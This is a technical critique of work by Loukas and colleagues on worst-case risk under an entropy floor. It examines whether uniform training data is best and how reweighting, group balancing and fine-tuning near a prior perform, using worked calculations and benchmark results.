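A uniform risk below e^(−γ) ensures only that the worst-case risk is less than 1, although Loukas and colleagues write that the uniform risk should be below this threshold to ensure that the worst-case risk is small. At γ = 1, for instance, a classifier with a uniform risk of 3.7%, a tenth of the threshold, still has a worst-case risk of 51%. In the ten-dimensional example, the worst-case risk is 81% at a uniform risk of 10⁻⁴ and 55% at 10⁻⁶. To reduce it to 10%, the uniform risk would have to be about 3 × 10⁻³².

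These error rates are much higher than the classifier could reach on the sub-cubes that motivated the budget. Each half-side sub-cube has 1/1,024 of the volume, so a classifier with uniform risk 0.0001 errs on at most 10.2% of a sub-cube, even if all its errors fall there. With a uniform risk of one in a million, the limit is 0.1%. The 81% and 55% come from other distributions with the same entropy shortfall, which put most of their mass on the error set and spread the rest over the whole domain. If the user is worried only about sub-cubes or other regions at least as large, a density cap of 1,024 matches that concern better than an entropy floor.

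### A test with simulated data

Loukas and colleagues also checked the bound on their artificial tasks in the unit square. Each task had four round Gaussian distributions with randomly placed centres, two for each class, and a point's correct label was the class with the higher likelihood. They trained a small neural network on between 100 and 10,000 uniformly drawn points and repeated the analysis for 35 tasks.

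Each network's test set was built greedily from 10,000 uniformly drawn points. It included every mislabelled point, plus the correctly labelled points that most raised the entropy, measured over 100 by 100 bins. The error rate on these test sets always stayed below the bound in Theorem 3.2.

This result adds little support for the bound, which is already proven. An error rate above the bound would have indicated a fault in the entropy estimate or the code. The experiment is more informative about how close a practical search comes to the worst case, but that evidence depends heavily on the experiment's design.

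Apart from errors in estimating entropy, a greedy search can only underestimate the worst case, because R(γ) is the maximum over all distributions that meet the floor and the search finds only one of them. Adding the best point at each step may not produce the best final set, since an early choice can rule out a better combination later. Loukas and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the measured risk and the bound to this limitation, and say that the greedy method comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the true optimum.

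That factor seems too large for error rates, because the number of test points limits them more strictly. A test set of N points occupies at most N bins, so its measured entropy is at most log N. An even spread over the 10,000 bins has entropy log 10,000, and a test set needs at least 3,679 points to come within 1 nat of that. If the network mislabels 1% of the original 10,000 points, it makes 100 errors, so the test set's error rate is at most 100/3,679 = 2.7%. The exact worst-case risk for r = 0.01 and γ = 1 is 35.7%, about 13 times as high. Measuring the 1-nat shortfall from the entropy of a uniform sample of 10,000 points, which is about 0.57 nats lower, raises the limit only to 4.8%.

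The greedy method uses each mislabelled point once and raises the error rate only by leaving out correct points. Weighting the points would avoid this limitation. For r = 0.01 and γ = 1, this would mean keeping all 10,000 points and giving each mislabelled point a weight of about 36 and each correct point about 0.65. This imitates the piecewise-uniform density directly, without a search. The resulting error rate is the value of R(γ) that bisection gives for the network's measured uniform risk.

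## Whether uniform training data are the best choice

For zero-one loss, the uniform risk r fixes the worst-case risk at every budget, which makes uniform training data an obvious choice. Loukas and colleagues give a formal argument for this choice in their Theorem 3.1. They suppose that a learner reaches the same error rate ε, below one half, on whatever distribution it trains on. Let F_p be the set of all classifiers with error rate ε under the training distribution p, and suppose that training on p could produce any of them. Then

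max over f ∈ F_u of R(γ) ≤ max over f ∈ F_p of R(γ), for every p.

The worst classifier that uniform training could produce therefore has a worst-case risk no higher than the worst that training on p could produce.

### The proof

The proof first shows that a larger error set means a higher worst-case risk. Let v be the error set's share of the domain's volume. The highest entropy at mass m is H(u) − kl(m‖v), and its derivative with respect to v is

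(m − v) / (v(1−v)).

This is positive when v is below m, and the worst-case m exceeds v at any positive budget unless v is 0 or 1. Enlarging the error set therefore allows a larger m within the same budget. The alternative condition of Loukas and colleagues, that the error set fills at most half the domain, can fail even when ε is small. If p puts 95% of its mass on a tenth of the domain, a classifier with ε = 0.05 may be wrong on the other nine tenths. The proof does not need that condition, so the theorem holds for every ε between 0 and 1.

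We still need to show that for any non-uniform p, some region has mass ε under p but a volume share above ε. Let A be the region formed by adding inputs in order of increasing density until their mass reaches ε, splitting ties arbitrarily. Let t be the density, relative to uniform, at which we stop adding inputs, and let v be A's volume share.

- If t < 1, then ε ≤ tv, so v > ε.
- If t > 1, the rest of the domain has mass 1−ε ≥ t(1−v), so 1−v < 1−ε and again v > ε.
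- If t = 1, then v ≥ ε, with equality only if p is uniform.

A classifier that errs exactly on A belongs to F_p and has uniform risk v. Every classifier in F_u has uniform risk ε, which is less than v. The inequality in the theorem is therefore strict, unless the worst-case risk after uniform training is already 100%.

### A domain with a dense half and a thin half

Suppose p puts 95% of its mass on one half of the domain and 5% on the other, and the trained classifier has an error rate of 5% under p. The classifier may be wrong everywhere in the half with 5% of the mass. Its uniform risk is then 50%, and its worst-case risk with a budget of 0.1 nats is 72%. With the same budget, a classifier that has a 5% error rate after uniform training has a worst-case risk of 17.3%, wherever its errors lie.

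Other classifiers with a 5% error rate under p do better, and some beat the uniformly trained one:

| Training distribution | Where the errors lie | Uniform risk | Worst-case risk, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Anywhere | 5% | 17.3% |
| p | All of the thin half | 50% | 72% |
| p | 50% of the thin half, 2.6% of the dense half | 26.3% | 47% |
| p | 24% of the thin half, 4% of the dense half | 14% | 31.5% |
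| p | Only in the dense half | 2.6% | 12.4% |

Theorem 3.1 compares only the first two rows. In a task with two equally common labels, guessing would give the third row, and being wrong on all of the thin half would be much worse than that. The last row could occur if the thin half were very easy. Errors usually concentrate where training examples are scarce, so the direction of the theorem's result is sensible, but 72% exaggerates the likely damage.

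Loukas and colleagues also tested the effect without choosing the errors adversarially. They trained networks on artificial tasks in the unit square, using 500 points drawn from a bell curve at its centre, and repeated this with wider and wider curves. At γ = 0.99, the worst-case risk, estimated with their greedy search, fell as the training data became more uniform. The result supports uniform training beyond what the theorem covers, but the tasks favoured it. The class centres were equally likely to be anywhere in the square, so nobody could have known beforehand which parts needed more examples.

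### Why the budget drops out

The recommendation to train on uniform data does not depend on γ, because R(γ) increases with r at every budget until it reaches 100%. A classifier with a uniform risk of 6% has a lower worst-case risk than one with 8% for every γ below log(1/0.06) = 2.81. Above that, both have a worst-case risk of 100%.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a similar result for robustness sets centred on the training distribution. For KL and a family of related divergences, worst-case and ordinary error rates rank classifiers identically as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. They considered this bad news because robust classification is supposed to prepare for a change of distribution, yet the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is just the one with the lowest error on the training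 distribution.

The two groups draw opposite lessons from the same fact because they centre their sets differently. The proof of Theorem 3.1 works for any reference distribution with a density if we replace volume by mass under the reference. If we train on any other distribution, errors can have more mass under the reference than under the training distribution. The general recommendation is therefore to train on the reference distribution, which is the centre of the ball. Loukas and colleagues arrive at the uniform distribution because an entropy floor makes it the centre. Someone who doubts that "uniform" means anything useful for photographs has the same reason to doubt the advice to train on uniform data.

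The objective and the source of the training data are separate choices. Minimising uniform risk is the right objective for zero-one loss under an entropy floor, however the learner works. If a learner could minimise that risk exactly, we would not need Theorem 3.1. In practice it has a finite sample, and uniform samples may not be the best way to get a low uniform risk. To get from the uniform objective to uniform training data, Loukas and colleagues assume that the attainable error is the same under every training distribution.

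### When uniform samples lose

Suppose there are two possible labels. Every input in the left half of the domain has the same label, while the right half consists of 1,000 equal cells, each labeled arbitrarily. The learner needs one example to learn the left half. In the right half, it remembers the labels of the cells it has seen and guesses the others.

If 2,000 training examples are drawn uniformly, about half of them fall in the left half, where one is enough. The learner misses about 36.8% of the cells in the right half and guesses half of those wrong, so its error rate under the uniform distribution is 9.2%. If 95% of the examples come from the right half instead, it misses only 14.9% of the cells there, and its error rate is 7.1% on its own training distribution and 3.7% under the uniform distribution. At γ = 0.1, the worst-case risk is about 24% after uniform training and 15% after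 the uneven training.

Whoever collected the uneven data had to know which half was hard. Without that knowledge, there is a better justification for uniform sampling than Theorem 3.1. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) studies a learner that masters each of K situations the first time it meets it, and learns nothing about the others. If situation k has probability π_k in training, the chance that the learner has still not met it after D examples is (1−π_k)^D. Suppose the test distribution can be any distribution over the K situations that meets an entropy floor, and is chosen before the training sample is drawn. The worst-case failure rate is then a convex function of the training probabilities, and renumbering the situations doesn't change it. Averaging any training distribution over all renumberings gives the uniform one, and by convexity this cannot raise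 the worst case. Uniform training is therefore optimal for every number of examples. This argument doesn't assume equal error rates, but it does assume that all situations are equally hard.

Real learners also generalise from one input to another, so some examples are more informative than others. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label changes once, at an unknown point. A learner that puts its boundary midway between the nearest examples on either side has an average error of about 0.5% after 100 uniform examples. If we know that the change lies between 0.4 and 0.6, drawing all 100 examples from that interval reduces the error to about 0.1%. At γ = 0.1, the worst-case risk falls from about 6.2% to 3.7%. However, uniform data help protect against mistaken assumptions about where the label changes. If it changes again at 0.8, a learner trained only on the narrower interval has no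 examples of that change and is wrong on a fifth of the domain.

In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves that the gap can be extreme, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. He considers rules that label n-bit strings yes or no, each with a secret n-bit key. A polynomial-time learner without the key cannot distinguish the labels of random strings from coin flips. Pérez-Guijarro then changes the rule on n particular strings so that their labels give the bits of the key.

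For n = 100, a uniform example is one of the special strings with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁹. A learner with uniform training data will almost certainly never see one, and its error rate on uniform test data stays near one half. A learner trained only on the special strings sees all of them after about 520 examples on average. It then knows the key and can label practically everything correctly. So the best training distribution can have very little entropy, even when the test distribution is uniform.

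The construction is artificial, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The construction also works only when computing time is limited, since a learner with unlimited time could find the rule from a moderate number of uniform examples. But it rules out any general theorem that uniform samples are best for efficient learners. Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem ignores inductive bias (the assumptions built into a model and its training) and the gap between the error on a finite sample and the true error.

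They also assume a fixed labelling rule. Suppose a classifier has a uniform risk of 5%, and the correct labels then change on 2% of the domain where it had been right. Its uniform risk rises to 7%, and its worst-case risk at γ = 0.1 rises from 17.3% to 20.9%. Uniform training offers no special protection against this, because a classifier trained on the old labels learns the old rule, whatever distribution the examples came from.

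### When something is known about the test inputs

Loukas and colleagues say that their theorem is less relevant when the designer has information about the test distribution, such as unlabelled test samples. Novikov works out the extreme case, where the designer knows the test distribution exactly. In his example, four situations have test probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The table shows the probability that the learner fails on the next test situation because that situation was not in its training data.

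| Training examples | Copy the test distribution | Uniform | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 56% | 39% |
| 5 | 17% | 24% | 16% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

With two examples, the best training distribution gives the two most common situations 62.5% and 37.5%, and omits the others. With 20, it is fairly close to uniform, at 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3% and 19.8%. Uniform training starts to do better than copying the test distribution at nine examples, because by then the learner has almost certainly met the common situations and most of its failures come from the rare ones. Novikov proves that the optimum tends to uniform as the number of examples grows, whatever the test distribution. This result again depends on learning each situation separately. The best training distribution also depends on the sample size in kernel regression, which predicts by comparing inputs with training examples,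 according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021).

Recent experiments give mixed evidence. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) compares ways of choosing training data for machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the forces between atoms. For a fixed amount of data, the loss relative to random sampling tended to increase with the KL divergence of the test chemistry from the training chemistry. The rank correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 over six combinations of model and test set. This is a good reason to match the training data to the test inputs when they are known, although a correlation doesn't show how much of the difference in loss the mismatch caused.

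A bin-packing experiment, in which items of various sizes must fit into as few bins as possible, had the opposite result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (2026) compares a policy trained on item sizes drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 with specialists trained on distributions matched to particular families of test problems. On one family of 480 problems, the specialist used more bins than the uniformly trained policy on 425 and fewer on none. The paper's explanation is that uniform sizes expose the policy to the widest variety of local configurations. Each specialist was trained only once, so chance may have contributed, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

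Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, optimise the training distribution. One of their applications is imaging the inside of a body from electrical measurements on its surface, where the experimenter can choose which voltages to apply. They assume a known family of test distributions, whereas an entropy floor is for users who cannot specify one. They minimise the average error over the family, not the worst case. Since expected risk is linear in the distribution, this average equals the risk under a single mixture of the whole family. Their procedure repeatedly fits a model and adjusts the training distribution to lower that risk, so the resulting distribution depends on the function to be learned and the type of model. In their tests, this gave lower errors than training on a fixed distribution.

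### Graded losses break the equivalence

Classifiers are usually trained on a surrogate such as log loss, because zero-one loss provides no useful gradient. Under a surrogate loss, average and worst-case risk can rank models differently. For example, in a task with two labels, model A might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the domain and 0.01 on the rest, while model B gives it 0.49 everywhere and so narrowly misclassifies every input.

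| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error rate | 5% | 100% |
| Average log loss under u | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Worst-case log loss, γ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Model B has the lower worst-case log loss once the budget exceeds about 0.074 nats, but a user who cares about errors would never choose it.

Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of robust training (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper surrogate loss, one that penalizes large mistakes more heavily. As an example with KL divergence, take the logistic loss ℓ = log(1 + exp(−z)), where the margin z is a score that is positive when the classifier is right. The worst-case distribution weights each example by exp(ηℓ). If the budget makes η = 1, the weight is 1 + exp(−z), and multiplying the slope of the logistic loss by it gives −exp(−z), the slope of the exponential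 loss exp(−z). A confidently misclassified example with z = −5 has a logistic loss of about 5 but an exponential loss of about 148, so a few outliers or wrong labels can dominate training.

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, both losses lead to a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, but with a restricted model they may not. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL budget of 0.5 nats for the robust version. On all eight, robust training gave a higher average test error rate than ordinary training, though the difference was sometimes tiny. On satimage, a dataset of satellite images, the error rate was 30.8% with robust training and 25.2% with ordinary training. The worst-case error rates at that budget are 79% and 73%, so robust training increased the worst-case error it was meant to reduce. It did achieve the lowest worst-case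 surrogate loss.

### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

For graded losses, Loukas and colleagues have a different result, Theorem C.1. If the loss is convex in the model's prediction, and the set of models F is convex and compact, then

max over q ∈ Q_γ of min over f ∈ F of E_q[ℓ] = min over f ∈ F of max over q ∈ Q_γ of E_q[ℓ].

On the left, an opponent chooses the test distribution and the learner then picks the best model for it. On the right, the learner picks first. The learner does at least as well by choosing second, so the left side is never larger. The two sides are equal by Sion's minimax theorem, which applies because expected risk is convex in the model and linear in the distribution, and because Q_γ is convex and compact.

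It follows that some distribution in Q_γ is least favourable, and a robust model is also an optimal model for ordinary training on it. But this distribution need not be uniform. Suppose the correct output is 0 on nine tenths of the domain and 1 on the remaining tenth, and the model must predict one constant everywhere. With squared loss, uniform training gives the constant 0.1. At γ = 0.1, a test distribution can put up to 25.7% of its mass on the small region, which raises that model's expected loss to 0.216. Training on this shifted distribution gives the constant 0.257, whose worst-case loss of 0.191 is the lowest any constant can achieve. In this example, the best training distribution changes as the budget grows, until γ reaches 0.51 nats and the best constant is one half.

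Theorem C.1 is therefore not a second argument for uniform data. It does not cover zero-one loss, which isn't convex, or neural networks of a fixed architecture, which don't form a convex set. If F contains a model that is right everywhere, both sides are zero and the theorem is trivial. Loukas and colleagues call it "somewhat abstract" and include it mainly for completeness.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, obtain a weaker result that does apply to neural networks. They show that, under mild conditions, every local minimum of a robust problem is a stationary point of ordinary training on a suitably weighted distribution. In their example, a linear classifier with ordinary training correctly classified 97% of a majority population and 58% of a minority. Minimising the worse of the two losses changed this to 83% and 82%. Different populations or a different model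 would need different weights, so they conclude that no training set is robust for every purpose. For non-convex losses, the stationary point may be a local maximum of the weighted loss, in which case ordinary training on the weighted data would move away from the robust solution.

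## Correcting training data that are not uniform

Training data accumulate where they are easiest to collect, so a learner that would ideally train on a uniform sample usually has to train on an uneven one. One remedy is reweighting, which makes examples from sparse regions count for more in the training loss. Loukas and colleagues analyse this method and a second one, fine-tuning a pretrained model gently enough that its parameters stay close to their starting values.

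### Weighting by inverse density

Let p be the training density and set w(x) = u(x)/p(x). Then

∫ p(x) w(x) ℓ(f, x) dx = ∫ u(x) ℓ(f, x) dx,

so the weighted average loss on a training sample estimates the uniform risk. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Since u is constant, weights proportional to 1/p(x) lead to the same trained model.

In the earlier example, one half of the domain holds 95% of the data and the other half holds 5%. Relative to uniform, the density is 1.9 in the dense half and 0.1 in the thin half, so the reciprocal weights are 0.526 and 10. For the earlier classifier that guesses in the thin half, weighting raises the measured error rate from 5% to 26.3%, which is the classifier's risk under the uniform distribution.

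The price is a noisier estimate. Among 10,000 examples, the 500 from the thin half now carry half of the total weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is 1,900 here, or 19% of the sample. If a classifier's errors are spread evenly and its uniform risk is 5%, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 10,000 uniform examples. The figure of 19% doesn't apply to every classifier, though. If all the errors lay in the dense half, the weighted estimate would be less noisy than one from a uniform sample of the same size.

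### How many examples reweighting needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, when the target is the uniform distribution u and the samples come from the training distribution p, an accurate estimate needs roughly exp(D(u‖p)) samples. The uniform distribution is the first argument of this divergence, whereas an entropy floor bounds a divergence in which it is the second. If the training distribution leaves any part of the domain empty, D(u‖p) is infinite and reweighting cannot correct for the missing part.

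In the example, D(u‖p) is 0.83 nats, so the threshold is e^0.83, or about 2.3 examples. Two or three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, so the threshold is only a rough guide, on a logarithmic scale, to the sample size needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the theorem's error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size, so getting its leading term down to 0.1 takes 10,000 times the threshold, or 23,000 examples here. The theorem also has a converse, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sets out for the probability of a rare event. If the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary too much, a sample far smaller than the threshold will very probably give an estimate that is much too low, because it usually misses the inputs with the largest weights.

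If ten independent coordinates each have the same imbalance as the two halves, the threshold e^D is about 4,000 examples, but an effective sample size of one takes 16 million. The two numbers differ because e^D depends on the average logarithm of the weights under u, while the effective sample size depends on their plain average, which a few huge weights can dominate. *Beyond exponential tilting* notes that e^D never exceeds the number of examples needed for an effective sample size of one, and that the gap between them has no limit. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the effective sample size is the relevant measure for a broad class of functions whenever the weights have a finite variance. It is therefore the safer measure to check.

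Loukas and colleagues apply Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem to a held-out validation sample. For a classifier with a uniform risk of 1% in the two-halves example, their formula requires about 230 million examples to guarantee, with 80% probability, an estimate within 2.2 percentage points of the true value. Calculating the variance directly gives a standard error of 0.23 percentage points with only 10,000 examples.

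### Theorem 4.2, term by term

When a learner trains on the weighted sample, its weighted training loss is too optimistic, because training favours models that happen to do well on those examples. Theorem 4.2 of Loukas and colleagues allows for this. For a loss between 0 and 1, weights between 0 and β, and n examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

uniform risk ≤ weighted training loss + (βλμ + L) · E[W₁(p, p_n)] + 2β √(2 log(1/δ)/n) + ∫ |u(x) − w(x)p(x)| dx.

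The integral measures how far the weighted training density is from uniform. It is zero for exact weights, and it grows if the density estimate is wrong or if a cap shrinks the largest weights.

The square-root term accounts for the randomness of the sample. It is proportional to β because an example with weight β can shift the weighted average by up to β/n.

In the remaining term, W₁(p, p_n) is the Wasserstein distance between the training density p and the sample p_n. The bracket is an upper bound on how steeply the weighted loss can change with the input. In it, λ, μ and L are the steepest slopes of the loss, the model and the weights. If the data fill d dimensions, the distance shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

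Exact weights remove the integral but make β large. The table shows this tradeoff for the two halves, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Cap β | Thin half's share of the weight | Effective sample size | Distance from uniform | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no effect) | 50% | 19% | 0 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 33% | 37% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 17% | 78% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9% | 97% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

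The last two columns add up to about 0.5 for every cap, so they don't help in choosing one at this sample size. By this sum, full weights are better with more data and a low cap is better with less. However, the proof's constants are loose, and the square-root term could be four times smaller. Then 10,000 examples would easily be enough to make full weights the better choice, unless the Wasserstein term dominates.

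It may well dominate. In the example the weight jumps from 0.526 to 10 at the boundary, so L is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee until someone smooths the jump. A classifier that outputs only labels has the same problem, because its output jumps at the decision boundary. The theorem also requires weights that don't depend on the training sample, but Loukas and colleagues fit the density to the training set in their experiments. The theorem is better read as an argument for moderate weights than as a source of numerical guarantees. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* reaches much the same trade-off by splitting the gap between target risk and weighted training risk into the bias of the estimated density ratio and the variability of the weighted loss.

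### From embeddings to weights

For real data, Loukas and colleagues fit the density to embeddings from a pretrained network. They use a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that turns Gaussian noise into the observed distribution through a series of invertible steps. They then weight each example by the inverse of its estimated density and cap the weights at the 99th percentile.

Weighting each sample by 1/p(x)^τ with τ below 1 gives a milder correction. In the two-halves example, τ = 0.5 gives the thin half 19% of the weight and leaves an effective sample size that is 72% of the actual one. Loukas and colleagues kept τ = 1 for simplicity.

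That may be too aggressive in many dimensions. If the embeddings followed a Gaussian distribution in 256 dimensions, the log density would vary by about 11 nats from one typical example to another. Even with the cap, the effective sample size would be about 1.4% of the data, because nearly all the weight would fall on the few least typical examples. In 8 dimensions it would be about 5%. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian, but a similar effect may explain why results depend so much on how the researchers compress the embeddings first.

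Another variant, label conditioning, fits a density for each label, multiplies it by the label's frequency, and then divides the weights by that frequency to boost rare labels. As written, this divides by the frequency twice, so a rare label could end up with more total weight than a common one. Either way, it changes the balance of labels as well as the spread of inputs, which goes beyond the recommendation from the theory of uniform inputs.

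### Results on seven datasets

On the artificial tasks in the unit square, reweighting lowered both the uniform and the worst-case risk, and its benefit did not shrink as the training set grew. The results on real data are much less consistent. The table gives means and standard deviations for the hardest test condition in each dataset. The last column shows the highest-scoring version of reweighting that added compression, label conditioning or both.

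| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Basic reweighting | Best refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 on new cameras | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 31.5 ± 1.8 | 35.5 ± 0.8 |
| ColoredMNIST, accuracy with colours reversed (%) | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 37.0 ± 10.7 |
| PovertyMap, correlation for the worst group in new countries | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.10 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy (%) | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 55.7 ± 4.2 | 69.4 ± 1.3 |
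| FMoW, worst-region accuracy in later years (%) | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 33.6 ± 1.2 | 33.7 ± 0.9 |
| Amazon, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer (%) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| Py150, accuracy on method and class names (%) | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 67.2 ± 0.1 | 67.2 ± 0.0 |

iWildCam gives the best evidence for the method. Basic reweighting added only half a point, well within the spread between runs, and scored below CORAL, a method that aligns features across cameras (32.8 ± 0.1). Compressing the embeddings to 256 dimensions raised the score to 33.5, label conditioning raised it to 34.9, and both together raised it to 35.5. Simply balancing the labels lowered it to 26.2, so the density does seem to have contributed something. Macro F1 is the better measure here because the table in the paper repeats the reweighted models' average accuracies, spreads included, for familiar and new cameras,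 which is probably a copying error.

The ColoredMNIST task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes. A digit's colour predicts its label in training, but the relation is reversed in the hardest test group. An accuracy of 10% means the model relies almost completely on colour. The jump to 37.0% required compression to 8 dimensions, label conditioning and a different rule for choosing the final model, which preferred parameters close to their initial values. Without that rule, the same weights gave 10.8%. A score of 37% is still worse than guessing, and its spread is very large. Moreover, the benchmark's designers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the probability of a label given the coloured image changes between the groups, and the shift is not a covariate shift.

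The task in PovertyMap is to predict an area's wealth from satellite images. For the worst group, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth rose from 0.57 to 0.65 in countries included in the training data, but barely changed in new countries.

Loukas and colleagues report that the density model fitted poorly on the last four datasets in the table. On FMoW, which classifies land use in satellite images, performance in the worst region improved by about one standard deviation. Average accuracy on Amazon reviews fell from 71.9% to 71.2%, and performance on Py150, a code-completion task, also fell slightly.

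The gain in the table for CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, came only with label conditioning. The label-conditioned method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.0% without compression and 69.4% with it. Ordinary label balancing, which uses no density model, reached 69.2 ± 0.9%, so there is no sign that the density model added anything.

Reporting the best of several variants also inflates a result. If four variants on iWildCam were equally good and differed only by chance, the best three-run average would still be expected to exceed the true value by about 0.8 points, far less than the 4.5-point gain. The winning variant also had the highest macro F1 on the validation set from new cameras, so selecting by that score would have picked the same variant. On ColoredMNIST, the selection rule accounted for most of the difference, and someone without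 access to the reversed group would have had little reason to use that rule instead of validation accuracy.

### Balancing labels and groups

A simpler approach divides the data into a few groups and gives each the same total weight. This makes the distribution uniform over the groups and leaves it unchanged within each one. It requires no density model, but someone has to define the groups.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets where each group combines a label with an attribute, such as blond men in photographs of celebrities. It compared weighting with subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 76.2% with weights that balance the labels, 78.4% with weights that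 balance the groups and 78.8% with group subsampling. A method that weights groups by their current loss reached 80.5%, mostly because of one dataset. On CivilComments, balancing the groups gave 72.0 ± 1.9%, balancing the labels 67.5 ± 0.6% and ordinary training 61.3 ± 2.0%.

Effective sample size does not explain why subsampling did well. The celebrity dataset has 162,770 training images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. Balancing the four groups by weighting leaves an effective sample size of about 20,000, while subsampling keeps 5,548 images. Yet subsampling had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6 ± 2.3, compared with 84.3 ± 1.8 for weighting.

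*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why discarding data helps when a model can fit every training example. With logistic loss, a linear classifier then converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the outermost examples of each class. Suppose there is one feature, and each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 10,000 values typically lies 3.85 from the mean, and the largest of 100 lies 2.51 from it. A class with 10,000 examples therefore pushes the boundary about 0.67, half the difference, towards a class with 100. Discarding 9,900 examples from the larger class restores the symmetry. If the values are uniform on an interval, both classes reach almost to its end, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling then makes no difference.

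Positive weights don't change which boundary has the widest margin, so in this limit reweighting has no effect. *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, reports experiments in which balancing classes by weights or repeated sampling helped at first, but worst-group accuracy fell back to the level of ordinary training over long runs. Subsampling a large class can also remove a small group inside it, so the paper proposes discarding only some of the larger class and balancing the rest by repeated sampling. Density-based weights presumably also lose their effect over long training, which makes it important to stop early.

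Deciding when to stop training requires suitable validation data. Idrissi and colleagues found that without attribute labels in the validation set, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

### Recent tests of balancing

Later studies still find large gains from balancing, but their baselines vary. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) first detects likely minority examples and then samples them more often. On Waterbirds, an image dataset of land and water birds pasted onto different backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. Ordinary training reached 72.6% in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) and 85.5% in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned it carefully, so the 2026 balanced model did worse than the best of these unbalanced models.

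*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that weighting works better when groups are defined partly by the label, since this also balances the classes. Conditioning on the label also helped on CivilComments. But balancing can do harm that average accuracy doesn't reveal. In one condition of *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), the rates at which a decision tree missed positive cases in two groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

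Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of uniform training for language models in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text selected in different ways, and averaged each model's accuracy over seven language tests.

| Selection method | Keeping 50% of the text | Keeping 40% |
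|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.66 | 47.66 |
| Uniform density | 47.51 | 47.98 |
| Leverage scores | 48.17 | 48.91 |

Selecting for uniform density was slightly worse than random selection in one case and slightly better in the other, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Leverage scores favour documents whose embeddings point in directions missing from the selection so far. Ma and colleagues argue that uniform density isn't the same as diversity, because points can be spread evenly over a low-dimensional subspace and still miss most directions. A text-quality filter beat all of these methods on the language tests, scoring 50.21 when keeping 40%, but its model was worse at predicting code than the one trained on text chosen by leverage scores.

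Density estimates for text can also mislead when documents are long. *GRIP* (2026) explains that the embeddings of long documents crowd into a narrow cone, so inverse-density sampling treats them as near-duplicates and discards them. *GRIP* corrects for this by giving long documents extra weight.

*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that random subsets had the best "coverage" in all its comparisons, but it measures coverage by how closely a subset resembles the full training set. A random subset should do well on that measure even if the full set is very uneven, so the result is little evidence that random selection is better than trying to make the data uniform.

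### Fine-tuning close to a prior

The second method of Loukas and colleagues doesn't require a density. Suppose that fine-tuning is random, so that it produces a distribution ρ over classifiers, and let π be the distribution before fine-tuning, the prior. Theorem 4.1 assumes that π is unbiased, meaning that at every input it picks each of the K labels with probability 1/K. Then, for zero-one loss,

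worst-case risk of ρ ≤ average training error of ρ + 2‖ρ − π‖₁,

where ‖ρ − π‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, which can be at most 2.

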